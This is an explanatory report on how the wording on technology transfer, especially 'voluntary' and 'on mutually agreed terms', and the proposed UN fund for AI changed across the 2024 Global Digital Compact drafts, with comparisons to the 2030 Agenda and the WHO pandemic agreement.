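# Technology transfer in the Global Digital Compact negotiations

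## What is the Global Digital Compact, and what does "on mutually agreed terms" mean?

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is an agreement among United Nations (UN) member states on digital cooperation, covering internet access, online safety, data and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. The library record of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) shows that the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

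The Compact does not bind states. As the UN explains in a guide to its decision-making, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and only the Security Council can adopt resolutions with legal force.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the Global Digital Compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. Two ambassadors, known as co-facilitators, then drafted the text and led the talks. Sweden and Rwanda held the role first, and Zambia replaced Rwanda in October 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. The Swedish and Zambian ambassadors published the first full version, the zero draft, on 1 April 2024.

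Developing countries negotiated mainly through the Group of 77 and China (the G77), with Uganda as its spokesperson in 2024. They disagreed with the United States over whether a promise to transfer technology should carry the qualifiers "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms".

### From draft to consensus

Delegations negotiate a UN text mostly in informal meetings, going through it line by line while the co-facilitators issue revised drafts. Informal meetings cannot take decisions, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' handbook on the General Assembly. The Assembly adopts the text later, in a formal meeting.

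According to the UN guide, the General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, because states are more likely to carry out a recommendation if they have accepted its wording. Consensus means only that no state asks for a vote. A state that dislikes a paragraph can let the resolution through and explain its reservations afterwards.

Before the formal meeting, the organisers may test for consensus with a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. The UN's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) sets out the version that the Assembly used during the COVID-19 pandemic, when delegates could not meet to adopt texts in person. The Assembly's president sent the draft to all members and gave them at least 72 hours to object by letter. If a state objected, the president told all members that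 the silence was broken. Consultations could then reopen, and a revised draft could go through the procedure again.

A single objection is enough to break silence, which gives one delegation, or a handful of them, real leverage over a phrase even without a majority. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) reports that more than ten states broke silence on the Compact.

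### Technology transfer and capacity building

Technology transfer here means providing developing countries with equipment, know-how, software or the rights to use them. Capacity building is help with skills, institutions, data and infrastructure, which a donor can give without transferring any technology.

UN texts group technology transfer and capacity building with finance as "means of implementation", which developing countries need to carry out what they have agreed. The third revision of the Compact, which the co-facilitators put under silence procedure in July 2024, lists financial resources, "capacity-building and the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms" (reproduced in UN 2024). "On mutually agreed terms" most naturally applies only to the transfer of technology. A government that pays for a training course doesn't give away anything a company owns, so it has less need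 of a safeguard.

Technology transfer and capacity building sometimes overlap. In the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, a treaty its members negotiated between 2022 and 2025, transfer includes "relevant knowledge, skills, technical expertise". Article 11 also lists capacity building among the measures governments may use to promote transfer, along with licensing and conditions on research funding and procurement (WHO, 2025).

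### Four wordings and one example

Suppose the health ministry of a low-income country wants an AI model, owned by a company in a richer country, that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The ministry wants a licence to install and adapt the model, and enough compute (the processing power for training and running AI models) to use it in its hospitals. Lessons for radiographers would be capacity building. A grant to rent time in the company's data centre would arguably be capacity building too, since the ministry would remain a customer. A licence to the model, together with servers and the know-how to run them, would be technology transfer.

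The company owes the ministry nothing under any UN wording, because only states are party to these promises. Finch, Schwalbe, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns related to Technology Transfer in the Pandemic Agreement*, make the same point about the WHO treaty, which does bind its parties. The wording does affect how much the company's government has promised to bring about and how freely the ministry's government can act if the company refuses.

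If states promise "the transfer of technology to developing countries" with no qualifier, the company's government has committed itself to a result. If the company refuses a licence or sets a price the ministry cannot pay, its government has not kept the promise and has to find another way. It might buy the licence itself, attach sharing conditions to the research grants it gives AI firms, or legislate. The company can expect pressure at home, though the wording does not set a price.

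**Transfer on favourable terms, including concessional and preferential terms, "as mutually agreed".** Concessional terms are below the market rate, and preferential terms are better than other customers get. The company would be expected to discount the licence and the compute, and its government would probably have to make that worthwhile with a subsidy or a cheap loan for the servers. "As mutually agreed" means that the two sides decide the size of the discount and whether to make a deal at all. But a licence at the full commercial price would fall short of the promise.

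**Transfer "on mutually agreed terms"** does not require a discount. A licence at list price satisfies the wording as well as a cheap one, so long as the ministry signs. The company's government has to help the two sides reach a deal and may offer inducements. It is less clear whether the government may pressure the company beforehand, for example by reserving a public contract for firms that have made the ministry an offer. The company would then have agreed to the terms, but under pressure.

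With "voluntary" added to "on mutually agreed terms", the company can decline to open talks at all, and its government has still kept its word, provided that it encouraged a deal. If the ministry's government uses a law that allows it to order a licence in a health emergency, the company can cite the added word to object that UN members understand technology transfer to be voluntary.

"Mutually agreed" refers to the supplier and the buyer, but their agreement may not be enough to transfer computing hardware. Advanced chips may also need an export licence, which only the supplier's government can grant.

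How much the word "voluntary" adds is disputed. Finch and colleagues, some thirty lawyers and health scholars, argue that it is redundant because agreed terms already imply willing parties, but also that it "would do more harm than good". These claims are compatible if the word adds nothing when describing the transfers a treaty asks for, but does harm when included in the definition of technology transfer, because the definition then excludes compulsory measures.

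### The 2030 Agenda

The phrases "as mutually agreed" and "on mutually agreed terms" were both in use before 2024. They appear in neighbouring targets of Goal 17 in the 2030 Agenda, the set of 17 Sustainable Development Goals that UN members adopted in 2015. The UK government's *Strengthen the means of implementation and revitalize the Global Partnership* reprints both phrases.

In target 17.6, states undertake to improve cooperation on science, technology and innovation, to improve access to them, and to "enhance knowledge-sharing on mutually agreed terms". In target 17.7, they undertake to promote the transfer of "environmentally sound technologies" to developing countries on favourable terms, including "concessional and preferential terms, as mutually agreed".

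Target 17.6 covers access to technology of every kind and the sharing of knowledge, on whatever terms the parties agree to. Target 17.7 covers the transfer of technology itself, on better than market terms, but only for environmentally sound technology. A model that reads X-rays falls under 17.6 but would be hard to fit under 17.7.

In April 2024, the G77 called both "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" unacceptable caveats, appealing to the 2030 Agenda. The appeal is strong against "voluntary", which appears in neither target 17.6 nor target 17.7. It is weaker against "on mutually agreed terms", because 17.6 uses that exact phrase and even the more generous 17.7 makes transfer depend on agreement. The G77 could fairly draw on the Agenda's language of favourable terms, but applying it to digital technology meant extending it beyond its original scope.

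### Why a qualifier matters in a text that binds nobody

Diplomats fight over such phrases partly because they expect them to reappear in later negotiations. Wording from a resolution that passed by consensus is usually called "agreed language", according to *The Importance of Consensus at the UN* by C-Fam, an advocacy group that follows UN negotiations. A delegation can propose this wording in the next negotiation and argue that everyone has already accepted it.

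In April 2025, Finch and colleagues wrote a letter for the negotiators of a binding treaty. Their arguments against the word "voluntary" included a 2024 General Assembly resolution on global health, which refers to transfer on mutually agreed terms without calling it voluntary. Within about a year, the resolution's non-binding wording had become evidence of what states regard as normal. The Compact's wording would become evidence in the same way, whichever phrase its drafters chose.

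### The American case for voluntary transfer

The United States set out its general position long before the Compact, in a statement to a UN workshop on clean technology. The statement is undated but appears to date from about 30 May 2013. The speaker praises a presentation by Dr Cuero, and the programme in the UN's *Capacity building to enhance the development, adoption and use* (2013) lists Raul Cuero for that day. IISD also reported on his talk at the workshop.

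The United States argued that private firms hold most of the technology in question, having developed it for a market, and that it spreads most efficiently through markets. A developing country's government can push a new technology through, but without the private sector's know-how and support services, its economy may be unable to bear the cost of keeping the equipment running. On this view, obliging firms to hand over intellectual property as a condition of investing distorts the market and makes the country less competitive. The United States therefore held that transfer "should be voluntary between parties", on mutually agreed terms. It argued that governments cannot successfully "pull" technology in, but can create the conditions in which firms will bring it, namely competition, investment and strong intellectual property rights. It added that no new institution, under the UN or elsewhere,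 would change this.

The point about support applies with some force to the ministry. A model that nobody there can update or repair will not stay useful for long, and reluctant suppliers teach poorly. The claim about competitiveness is weaker. The United States cited a correlation between competitiveness and the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings, but protection of property rights is only one of several components of those rankings, so the correlation shows little about compulsory transfer. States have reason to prefer voluntary deals because compulsory transfer often goes badly, but that does not mean they should give it up for cases where no deal is available.

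### KEI's reply

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit organisation that works on intellectual property and access to medicines, addresses that last question. Its argument was about the WHO pandemic agreement, where the same phrases caused the same dispute.

Love (2024) argues in *KEI comments on six references to "mutually agreed terms"* that rich countries use compulsion themselves. During COVID-19 the US government used the Defense Production Act to alter supply contracts and dictate manufacturing decisions. It also included a standard clause in its own contracts authorising contractors to use patented inventions without the owner's consent, and Love points to a database of more than 350 agreements with that clause. The Bayh-Dole Act attaches take-it-or-leave-it conditions to inventions from publicly funded research. In Europe, the European Parliament's position on a draft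 law, adopted in March 2024, would let the European Commission oblige companies to hand over know-how, on the ground that a patent licence alone is often not enough to make a vaccine.

In Love's strict reading, terms that a statute dictates are not "mutually agreed". He concludes that neither the United States nor the European Union would ever accept the phrase as a limit on its own conduct, and that it serves instead as a "predictable pretext for bilateral pressure" on developing countries that attach conditions to public funding, procurement or regulatory approval. Knowledge Ecology International's *KEI Comment on the Footnote in Article 11 Regarding Technology Transfer* (2025) adds that the wording could influence courts and legislatures in those countries. Love also fears lawsuits by foreign investors. When the tobacco company Philip Morris sued Uruguay over its packaging rules, the WHO's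 tobacco treaty helped Uruguay defend them, but a health treaty that limited technology transfer to mutually agreed terms might help the investor instead.

The first half of this argument is well supported. The American powers are set out in statute, and Finch and colleagues add a German law on epidemics. The second half is a forecast. Love's investor cases concern cigarette packets and a landfill permit, and none was decided on wording about technology. Lawsuits are also less likely under the Compact, because it creates no treaty obligations. However, governments can come under political pressure without a treaty, so KEI's worry still applies to the Compact in that respect.

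### The footnote in the pandemic agreement

The WHO negotiators tried several wordings. A version from September 2024 defined transfer as "non-coercive" and on mutually agreed terms, without prejudice to "other measures that parties may take" under their own laws. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) liked the clause about other measures and complained when later drafts dropped the word "other". It also wanted the footnote to define only the obligations in the treaty, and warned in *Day 3 of WHO INB 13, negotiations on a pandemic agreement* that a general definition could serve as a precedent in other agreements.

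Talks on the WHO pandemic agreement nearly collapsed in April 2025. Ellen 't Hoen, a lawyer who has long worked on access to medicines, writes in *Transfer of technology and know-how for the production of pandemic-related health products* (Medicines Law & Policy, 2025) that the European Union, urged on by Germany, sought to define transfer as "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms", but developing countries refused. The compromise replaced "voluntary" with "as mutually agreed", which footnote 8 of the agreement defines as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", "without prejudice to the rights and ..." under other international agreements (WHO, 2025).

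"Willingly undertaken" is very close to "voluntary". According to the Global Observatory's *How the Landmark Pandemic Agreement Addresses Technology Transfer* (2025), Germany declared at the close of the talks that it understood transfer under the agreement to be voluntary. 't Hoen considers the rest of the footnote more important because it preserves governments' existing rights to compel access, above all the right to issue compulsory licences under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Unlike the September 2024 draft, though, the final footnote does not mention measures under domestic law. Ramakrishnan, in *No assurance of technology transfer during pandemic outbreaks*, objects that the agreement still does not secure transfer in an emergency, when countries need it most.

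Under terms like these, the ministry's government could still order the company to license a patent where trade law allows it, but the licence might not be much use if the company kept the model's inner workings secret. 't Hoen reports that negotiators had also tried and failed to include a power to compel access to trade secrets across borders.

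## How did the wording on technology transfer change between April and September 2024?

On 29 February 2024, a month before the co-facilitators had a draft, delegations took positions on technology transfer while commenting on a short outline of the Compact. According to Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024), the United States asked that calls to share or transfer technology or know-how be "voluntary and on mutually agreed terms".

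The G77 was more concerned with where technology transfer would appear. In the group's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), delivered at the same meeting, Uganda's delegate asked for it to be included in the section on AI, alongside capacity building. The G77 also wanted the Compact's follow-up to monitor whether developing countries were getting technology, training and finance.

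Three weeks earlier, in the parallel talks on the Pact for the Future, the G77 had already called for technology transfer "on favorable terms for developing countries". The phrase appeared in its 7 February statement on the Pact's science and technology chapter, in a passage about governing AI and other new technologies. The G77 also asked states to recognise the importance of flexibilities in intellectual property rights, meaning exceptions such as compulsory licences, for future global shocks. The request for favourable terms went further than the 2030 Agenda, which promises them only for environmentally sound technology.

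It is hard to tell how far other rich countries shared the American position. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland all spoke on 29 February, but Digital Watch lists them only under other subjects, such as human rights for the EU and AI governance for Japan. Digital Watch does not present its summary as complete, so the omission is only weak evidence that these delegations had no view on technology transfer. Narayanan (2025), a policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, counts technology transfer among the "historical points of disagreement" in the talks, but does not say which countries took which side. Only the United States is documented as requesting both qualifiers for the Compact, though the EU pressed for "voluntary" in the WHO pandemic talks a year later.

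### The G77's complaint about the zero draft

The zero draft came out on 1 April. On 5 April the G77 complained of "excessive caveating of technology transfer language", citing "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". It said this language went beyond the 2030 Agenda and was unacceptable.

The complaint describes the Agenda accurately on "voluntary" but only partly on "on mutually agreed terms". The Agenda makes both knowledge sharing and technology transfer depend on agreement, though it also promises favourable terms for transferring environmentally sound technology.

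The word "excessive" is harder to match to the draft, because only one of the three mentions of technology transfer in the digital economy section is qualified. In the text reproduced by Digital Watch, paragraph 16 lists "technology transfers" among the opportunities that digital access brings, and paragraph 19(c) commits states to promote "knowledge-sharing and technology transfer initiatives". Only paragraph 17 qualifies the transfer, referring to legal and regulatory conditions that support "the voluntary transfer of digital technologies on mutually agreed terms to developing countries". It is also the only one of the three that names developing countries as the recipients, which may be why the G77 objected so strongly.

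| Version (2024) | Paragraphs that mention technology transfer | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | 16, 17, 19(c) | "Voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", both in 17 only |
| Rev 1, 15 May | 18, 19, 21(e) | "On mutually agreed terms" in all three |
| Rev 2, 26 June | 18, 19, 21(e) | "On mutually agreed terms" in all three |
| Rev 3, 11 July | 8(l), 18, 19, 21(f) | "On mutually agreed terms" in all four |
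| Adopted text, 22 September | 8(l), 18, 19, 21(f) | "On mutually agreed terms" in all four |

### Rev 1 removes one qualifier and spreads the other

The first reading was planned for 12 April, but the G77 asked for more time, and delegations held it on 2 and 3 May. IISD reports that the co-facilitators told delegations that Rev 1 drew on that reading and on states' oral and written comments.

The G77 had complained about two qualifiers in the old paragraph 17, "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". In Rev 1, which Digital Watch also reproduces, the co-facilitators deleted "voluntary" but kept "on mutually agreed terms" and added it to the two paragraphs that had carried no condition.

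This looks like a compromise. The United States had wanted both phrases attached to every call for transfer, and it got one of them everywhere. The G77, which had wanted neither, succeeded in removing the phrase that had less support in the 2030 Agenda. It is unclear whether the co-facilitators thought of this as a trade, but they could defend the outcome to both sides by pointing to the Agenda.

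The added phrase changes little for the health ministry that wants an AI model to read chest X-rays. Even the zero draft, which set no conditions, would have committed states only to promote transfer initiatives, and a government can do that for years without producing a single licence. The deletion matters somewhat more, because a company that objects to a compulsory licence cannot cite the Compact as evidence that UN members regard technology transfer as voluntary.

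The G77 did not repeat its complaint about the qualifiers when the co-facilitators presented Rev 1. In its statement of 16 May, it welcomed the inclusion of "several key aspects" of its position and promised flexibility. The draft was a day old and the G77 said it still had to examine it closely, so the statement does not amount to acceptance. Delegations went through the draft section by section on 6 and 7 June and met again on 20 and 21 June. The co-facilitators then left all three phrases unchanged in Rev 2.

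### Means of implementation in Rev 2 and Rev 3

The later changes concerned the broader promise of finance, technology and capacity building. On 5 April the G77 had asked the co-facilitators to treat means of implementation as "a cross-cutting aspect in all objectives", because developing countries could not otherwise reach the goals in the draft.

The co-facilitators first responded in the opening of Rev 2, where they added that closing digital divides would require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". The sentence did not mention technology or specify who would provide the means, but it did set a standard for them. Predictability matters to a ministry that has to budget for servers and staff over several years.

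The co-facilitators removed the sentence two weeks later. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) replaces it with a new principle, 8(l), under which states promise to "enhance partnerships" so that developing countries receive "the required means of implementation". The principle lists finance, capacity building and the transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms. The adopted Compact has the same wording, which the South Centre (2025) quotes.

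Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, considers the new principle little more than "an expression of good wishes", given what the co-facilitators cut from the financing provisions at the same time. He is right that the promise is loose, because states undertake only to enhance partnerships, and the word "required" leaves open who decides what is required.

Still, the principle gave the G77 two things that the deleted sentence had not: an explicit mention of technology transfer, and a place in a list that the Compact describes as cross-cutting. The AI section of Rev 3, paragraphs 49 to 62, offers capacity building, partnerships and access to open models and computing resources, but not technology transfer, and the AI section of the adopted text does not mention it either. The G77 therefore did not get what it requested on 29 February. But because the principle is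 cross-cutting, a developing country can argue that it covers AI like everything else in the Compact, subject to mutually agreed terms.

### The broken silence of July 2024

Rev 3 is dated 11 July. The co-facilitators sent it to member states on Friday 12 July under a silence procedure, without publishing it. *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), from the German internet registry DENIC, gives the deadline as 17 July, but ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), from a coalition of civil society groups, gives it as 3 pm New York time on 16 July.

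The earlier date is almost certainly right. Disspain (2024) announced that states had broken silence in a message titled *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance*, sent to a mailing list run by ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system. The message is timestamped 21:45 on 16 July in central Europe, which was 15:45 in New York.

Disspain listed the objectors as the G77, India, Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, "EC" and others. "EC" probably means the European Commission rather than Ecuador, since Surasky and DENIC both name the EU among the objectors. India belongs to the G77 but evidently also had objections of its own.

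The reasons are less well documented than the names. Surasky, who says that he learned of them indirectly, identifies three blocks of text that states reopened because the complaints about them were the most substantial:

- paragraphs 26 to 28, on internet governance
- paragraphs 49 to 56, on the governance of AI
- paragraphs 63 to 72, on follow-up.

None of these contains the wording on technology transfer. DENIC says the objections "from a Western perspective" concern data governance, AI, the proposals for new institutions and processes, and weak support for the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to governments, companies and civil society. It does not list technology transfer among them.

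None of these accounts explains why the G77 objected, but its statement of 5 April suggests some possible reasons. In it, the G77 insisted that governments lead public policy on the internet, wanted the follow-up provisions to respect national sovereignty, and was wary of new bodies because of their cost. These concerns fit two of Surasky's three blocks quite well. The G77 may also have objected to the qualifiers, but if it did, the objection was not strong enough to change the text.

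### From Rev 4 to adoption

*Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), published by DNSRF, a research group on the internet's naming system, reports that countries that break silence reopen only the passages they object to. By that account, the 16 July deadline effectively settled the wording on technology transfer two months before the summit.

The co-facilitators scheduled talks on the contested passages for 19 August, according to *GDC updates* (Markovski, 2024), a post to the same mailing list. DENIC gives the date as 17 August, which was a Saturday. Rev 4 followed on 27 August. Alexander (2024) forwarded it to the list the next day, and another member reported that states had until 3 pm on 29 August to object.

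DNSRF's comparison shows that, during the August bargaining, the co-facilitators softened the language on keeping internet governance global and on how far earlier UN processes would oversee the Compact. They also replaced the requirement that restrictions on internet access be necessary and proportionate with a reference to national legislation that complies with international law. DNSRF leaves AI and data governance to other analysts.

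The UN's page of revisions stops at Rev 3, so this account of the later drafts relies on people who received them privately. Narayanan reports that states also broke silence on the final draft. The co-facilitators then sent a version dated 6 September to the president of the General Assembly. Replying to Alexander (2024) in *Latest on GDC*, Justin Fair of the US State Department wrote that the co-facilitators had changed only two paragraphs of Rev 4. Another member of the list, who had seen a comparison, identified these as the paragraph on internet shutdowns and one in which "exploitation" had replaced "abuse".

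The four passages on technology transfer in the adopted text match those in Rev 3, and neither of the September changes affected them. They were almost certainly the same in Rev 4. Fair added that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact and were focusing on the Pact, which was in more trouble. An earlier version of the Pact had failed its own silence procedure that month, according to IISD's *Updated Programme for the Summit of the Future Available*, and its co-facilitators circulated another version on 13 September, nine days before adoption.

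According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future opposing UN intervention in states' domestic affairs, but the General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Global Digital Compact on 22 September.

### Unilateral coercive measures

The G77 also wanted the Compact to deal with unilateral coercive measures, the UN term for sanctions that states impose without Security Council approval. On 29 February it asked for the principles to address these measures as one of the obstacles that developing countries face in obtaining digital technology. On 5 April it regretted that the zero draft did not put more emphasis on such obstacles.

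The request is directly relevant to the phrase "mutually agreed terms", because a government that imposes sanctions can forbid a sale that the health ministry and the company have both agreed to, as with export licences for chips.

The co-facilitators did not adopt the request, and Rev 3 mentions no such measures in its principles or commitments, although two of the commitments are related. The G77 had asked for an "open, fair, inclusive, and non-discriminatory environment for digital development", and Rev 1 included a commitment in nearly the same words. In Rev 2 the co-facilitators tied that commitment to helping small firms compete, which made it less about relations between states. In Rev 3 they added a commitment to "stable and resilient supply chains" for digital products. A government under sanctions could cite either commitment, but a government imposing them could easily reply that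 neither commitment mentions sanctions.

Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, spoke for the G77 at the summit on the day of adoption and called for the immediate elimination of unilateral coercive measures. She described the Pact and its annexes as opportunities to speed up work on the Sustainable Development Goals "albeit their shortcomings", which she did not list.

### The two AI resolutions and later UN texts

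While delegations negotiated the Compact, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI. Resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, led by the United States, concerns safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. Resolution 78/311 of 1 July, led by China, concerns international cooperation on AI capacity building. DENIC describes both as aimed mainly at the Global South.

The G77 had tried to keep the American resolution from determining the outcome of the Compact negotiations. On 29 February, while that resolution was still under discussion, the group said that the talks on it were preliminary and "should not preempt" those on the Compact. In Rev 3, the co-facilitators did not link the Compact to either resolution, which Surasky finds incredible. They had a diplomatic reason to leave both out, since citing one sponsor's resolution would have invited a demand to cite the other's.

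Narayanan reports that within months of the Compact's adoption, member states were uncomfortable about copying its language into new resolutions. This was most visible in the Assembly's economic committee, during talks on a resolution about information technology and development (79/194). She does not say which states objected or to which passages.

That reluctance affects the G77 more than the other side. "On mutually agreed terms" has been in the 2030 Agenda since 2015, so a delegation that wants the phrase in a new text can cite the Agenda without mentioning the Compact. The G77's gain was the removal of "voluntary". To use that as a precedent, a delegation has to argue that states considered the word in 2024 and left it out, which works only if other states accept the Compact as a guide.

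## What happened to the proposed UN fund for AI?

In April 2024, the co-facilitators proposed a UN fund for AI with a target of $100 million. By September, states had agreed only to ask for a report on financing options. The co-facilitators changed the Compact's wording on technology transfer much less, by only a few words.

### From a fund to a list of options

In paragraph 50(b) of the zero draft, which Digital Watch reproduces, the co-facilitators asked the Secretary-General to establish a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development. The fund was to encourage the creation of good data sets, train people, promote AI for the Sustainable Development Goals and support "compute capacity that can apply existing AI models to localized data sets". A health ministry, for example, could have used such compute to run an existing X-ray model on its own patients' scans.

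Paragraph 51 set a target of $100 million for the fund's launch in 2025. The money was to come from voluntary contributions by governments, companies and foundations.

| Version (2024) | Fund | Sum | Task for the Secretary-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Yes | Target of $100 million at launch in 2025 | Establish the fund, consult donors, report on progress |
| Rev 1, 15 May | Yes | Initial $100 million at launch in 2025 | Establish the fund, consult donors, report on progress |
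| Rev 2, 26 June | Yes | None | Establish the fund, consult contributors, report within 12 months |
| Rev 3, 11 July | No | None | Develop "innovative financing options" |
| Adopted text, 22 September | Mentioned only as a recommendation | None | Develop "innovative voluntary financing options" |

The zero draft also named a UN Digital Cooperation Fund among the facilities that might finance the Compact as a whole. The co-facilitators left that fund out of Rev 1, according to the text Digital Watch reproduced. In Rev 2 they removed the $100 million and reduced the AI fund's tasks to a general sentence about capacity building. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* lists this change as "lighter language".

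Two weeks later, Rev 3 removed the AI fund itself. The same draft added principle 8(l), which gave developing countries a general promise about means of implementation, some of which the fund might have supplied.

States rewrote the paragraph again after they broke silence on Rev 3. In Rev 3, they had invited the Secretary-General to develop options. In the adopted paragraph 63, they requested that he do so and that he take into account the recommendations on a global fund from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts he had convened. Supporters of a fund could count both changes as gains. But the options now had to be "voluntary", a word the co-facilitators had deleted from the wording on technology transfer in May, and "complementary to relevant United Nations funding mechanisms". States also removed the phrase "especially in developing countries" from the sentence on investment.

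This rewrite almost certainly happened in August, because the co-facilitators changed only two other paragraphs after Rev 4. The Advisory Body published its final report in September, so negotiators were apparently referring to a recommendation that was not yet final.

### Arguments over the fund

It is not clear which governments opposed the fund in 2024. The best clue comes from a later negotiation, the General Assembly's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), completed in December 2025. According to GPD's *WSIS+20* (2025), G77 members called for new financial mechanisms for digital infrastructure and capacity building, the United States opposed creating any, and the European Union and others preferred to make better use of existing ones.

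The sides were probably similar in 2024, since the word "complementary" in paragraph 63 fits the European position well. But a different US administration negotiated the Compact, and it may have been less hostile to a fund. The G77 also had reservations about the cost of new UN bodies, although donors would have paid for this one.

Some of the hesitation may have been about timing. Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation, advised against pre-empting the Advisory Body, which was still holding consultations. Its advice was about UN institutions for AI in general, not the fund in particular (GPD, 2024).

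The fund's most prominent defender was the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI itself. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents a majority consensus of members who served in a personal capacity. They argued that no existing global fund had both the scale and the mandate to "put a floor under the AI divide". The UN's Joint SDG Fund, for example, had trouble raising private money, had little expertise in AI and did not always pay governments directly.

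One member, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, compared AI to climate change. Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* reports her view that rich countries had dealt with that problem while leaving the global south unable to do so. The comparison supports acting early, but it is a weaker argument for another fund, because climate finance is fragmented across many funds. Secretary-General António Guterres later cited that fragmentation as a reason to coordinate donors for AI.

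Paragraph 63 emphasises private and philanthropic money, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Technology companies have much of the equipment and expertise, while aid budgets are under pressure. A company that expects paying customers also has a reason to keep its servers running after a grant would have ended. But private investors often stay out of the countries with the least AI capacity because they expect too low a return there. Foundations can ignore returns, but they choose which countries and causes to fund.

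### Open models and "affordable compute resources"

The adopted Compact has four main provisions on AI capacity building, besides a general reference to it in paragraph 53. Each uses a different verb in the text that the United Nations publishes:

- In paragraph 55(c), states "will help to build capacities", especially in developing countries, to access, develop, use and govern AI.
- In paragraph 60, they "encourage" partnerships that increase access to open AI models, open training data and compute.
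- In paragraph 61, they "will leverage" existing mechanisms to ease access to AI applications and build capacity in high-performance computing.
- In paragraph 62, they "will promote" cooperation between countries to support high-quality data sets and "affordable compute resources".

None of these provisions identifies a provider, an amount or a deadline. Paragraph 55(c) is the most demanding, because helping requires states to act themselves, but a training course would be enough. A state could satisfy paragraph 60 by praising a partnership between two other states. The Compact also does not define "affordable" for compute, although the co-facilitators' zero draft had defined affordable broadband as a subscription costing less than 2% of the average income of the poorest 40% of a country's population.

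The language on access improved while the funding was being removed from the drafts. Rev 1 mentioned only "compute capacity" in its paragraph on cooperation between countries. In Rev 2, which gave no sum for the fund, the co-facilitators added references to open AI models and affordable compute resources, and they kept both in the final text.

The co-facilitators were less generous in paragraph 51, on the overall purpose of cooperation. In Rev 2, states were to support developing countries in building "AI talent, data and compute capacities", which the co-facilitators shortened to "AI capacities" in Rev 3. The longer phrase would have helped a government argue that it needed its own computing hardware, while the shorter one is broad enough to cover a course for civil servants. The loss was small, since Rev 1 had also referred only to "AI capacities" at that point, but the Compact now mentions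 compute mostly as something countries should have access to.

For a country whose health ministry can find a suitable open model, the removal of the $100 million fund probably mattered more than any qualifier on technology transfer. The ministry can download and adapt the model under a standard licence without negotiating with the owner, so it has little reason to worry about whether technology transfer is voluntary or on mutually agreed terms. But it still needs servers, electricity and staff, which the fund could have helped to pay for.

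### The Secretary-General's 2025 report

Guterres presented his options in the United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966), dated 2 July 2025. His central proposal was a Global Fund for AI, the idea that states had removed a year earlier.

He sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0 ("AI nascent") to tier 4 ("AI developers"). Countries in tier 0 have weak infrastructure, few experts and hardly any structured data, and most have no national AI strategy. In 2024, 59% of all UN members had no such strategy, compared with 84% of the least developed countries.

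To reach tier 1, a country needs what Guterres calls a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", which consists of a basic level of skills, compute, data and models, plus a national strategy and international collaboration. A country would typically have a small amount of computing equipment at home and rent the rest through the cloud. That should allow the health ministry to pilot its X-ray model and adapt it to local patients, though not necessarily to run it in every hospital. Officials would also gain enough experience to write rules for AI and take part in international talks about it.

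Guterres proposes an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, which would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years and help some advance towards tier 2. He does not say how many countries or what the minimum would cost for any one of them, so the estimate is difficult to check. The UN classes 92 states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing countries. Divided equally among them, the money would come to about $11 million to $33 million each, compared with about $1.1 million each from the $100 million in the zero draft.

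Much larger sums had already been promised. A summit on AI in Africa had resolved in early 2025 to create a $60 billion fund, and the European Union had announced €200 billion of investment in AI. Guterres argues that several such announcements do not identify where the money will come from, and that a significant share of existing funds focus on one country or subregion. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might receive nothing. This is the report's best argument for a global fund, because it applies even if every regional promise is kept.

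A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of the recipients and other stakeholders would direct the fund. Guterres does not specify how many seats the recipients would hold. Independent experts would assess proposals, and the fund would close once it had met its goals.

### Where the money would come from

The fund would rely mainly on contributions from governments and foundations. Guterres adds several other funding options, two of which draw on global health programmes.

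| Option | How it would work | Figures given |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions on digital transactions | Large technology platforms donate a small share of the value of transactions | 0.01% to 0.05%; a charge on airline tickets has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006 |
| Digital asset contributions | Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services donate a small share of transactions | None |
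| Co-financing | Development banks lend alongside the fund's grants | None |
| AI development bonds | Investors provide money at once, and donor governments repay them over time | Donors to vaccine bonds pledge for 10 to 20 years; the bonds nearly doubled the Gavi vaccine alliance's funding in its first five years |
| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt, and the debtor invests an equivalent amount in AI capacity | None |
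| Investment in local companies | Grants reduce the risk for private investors | None |

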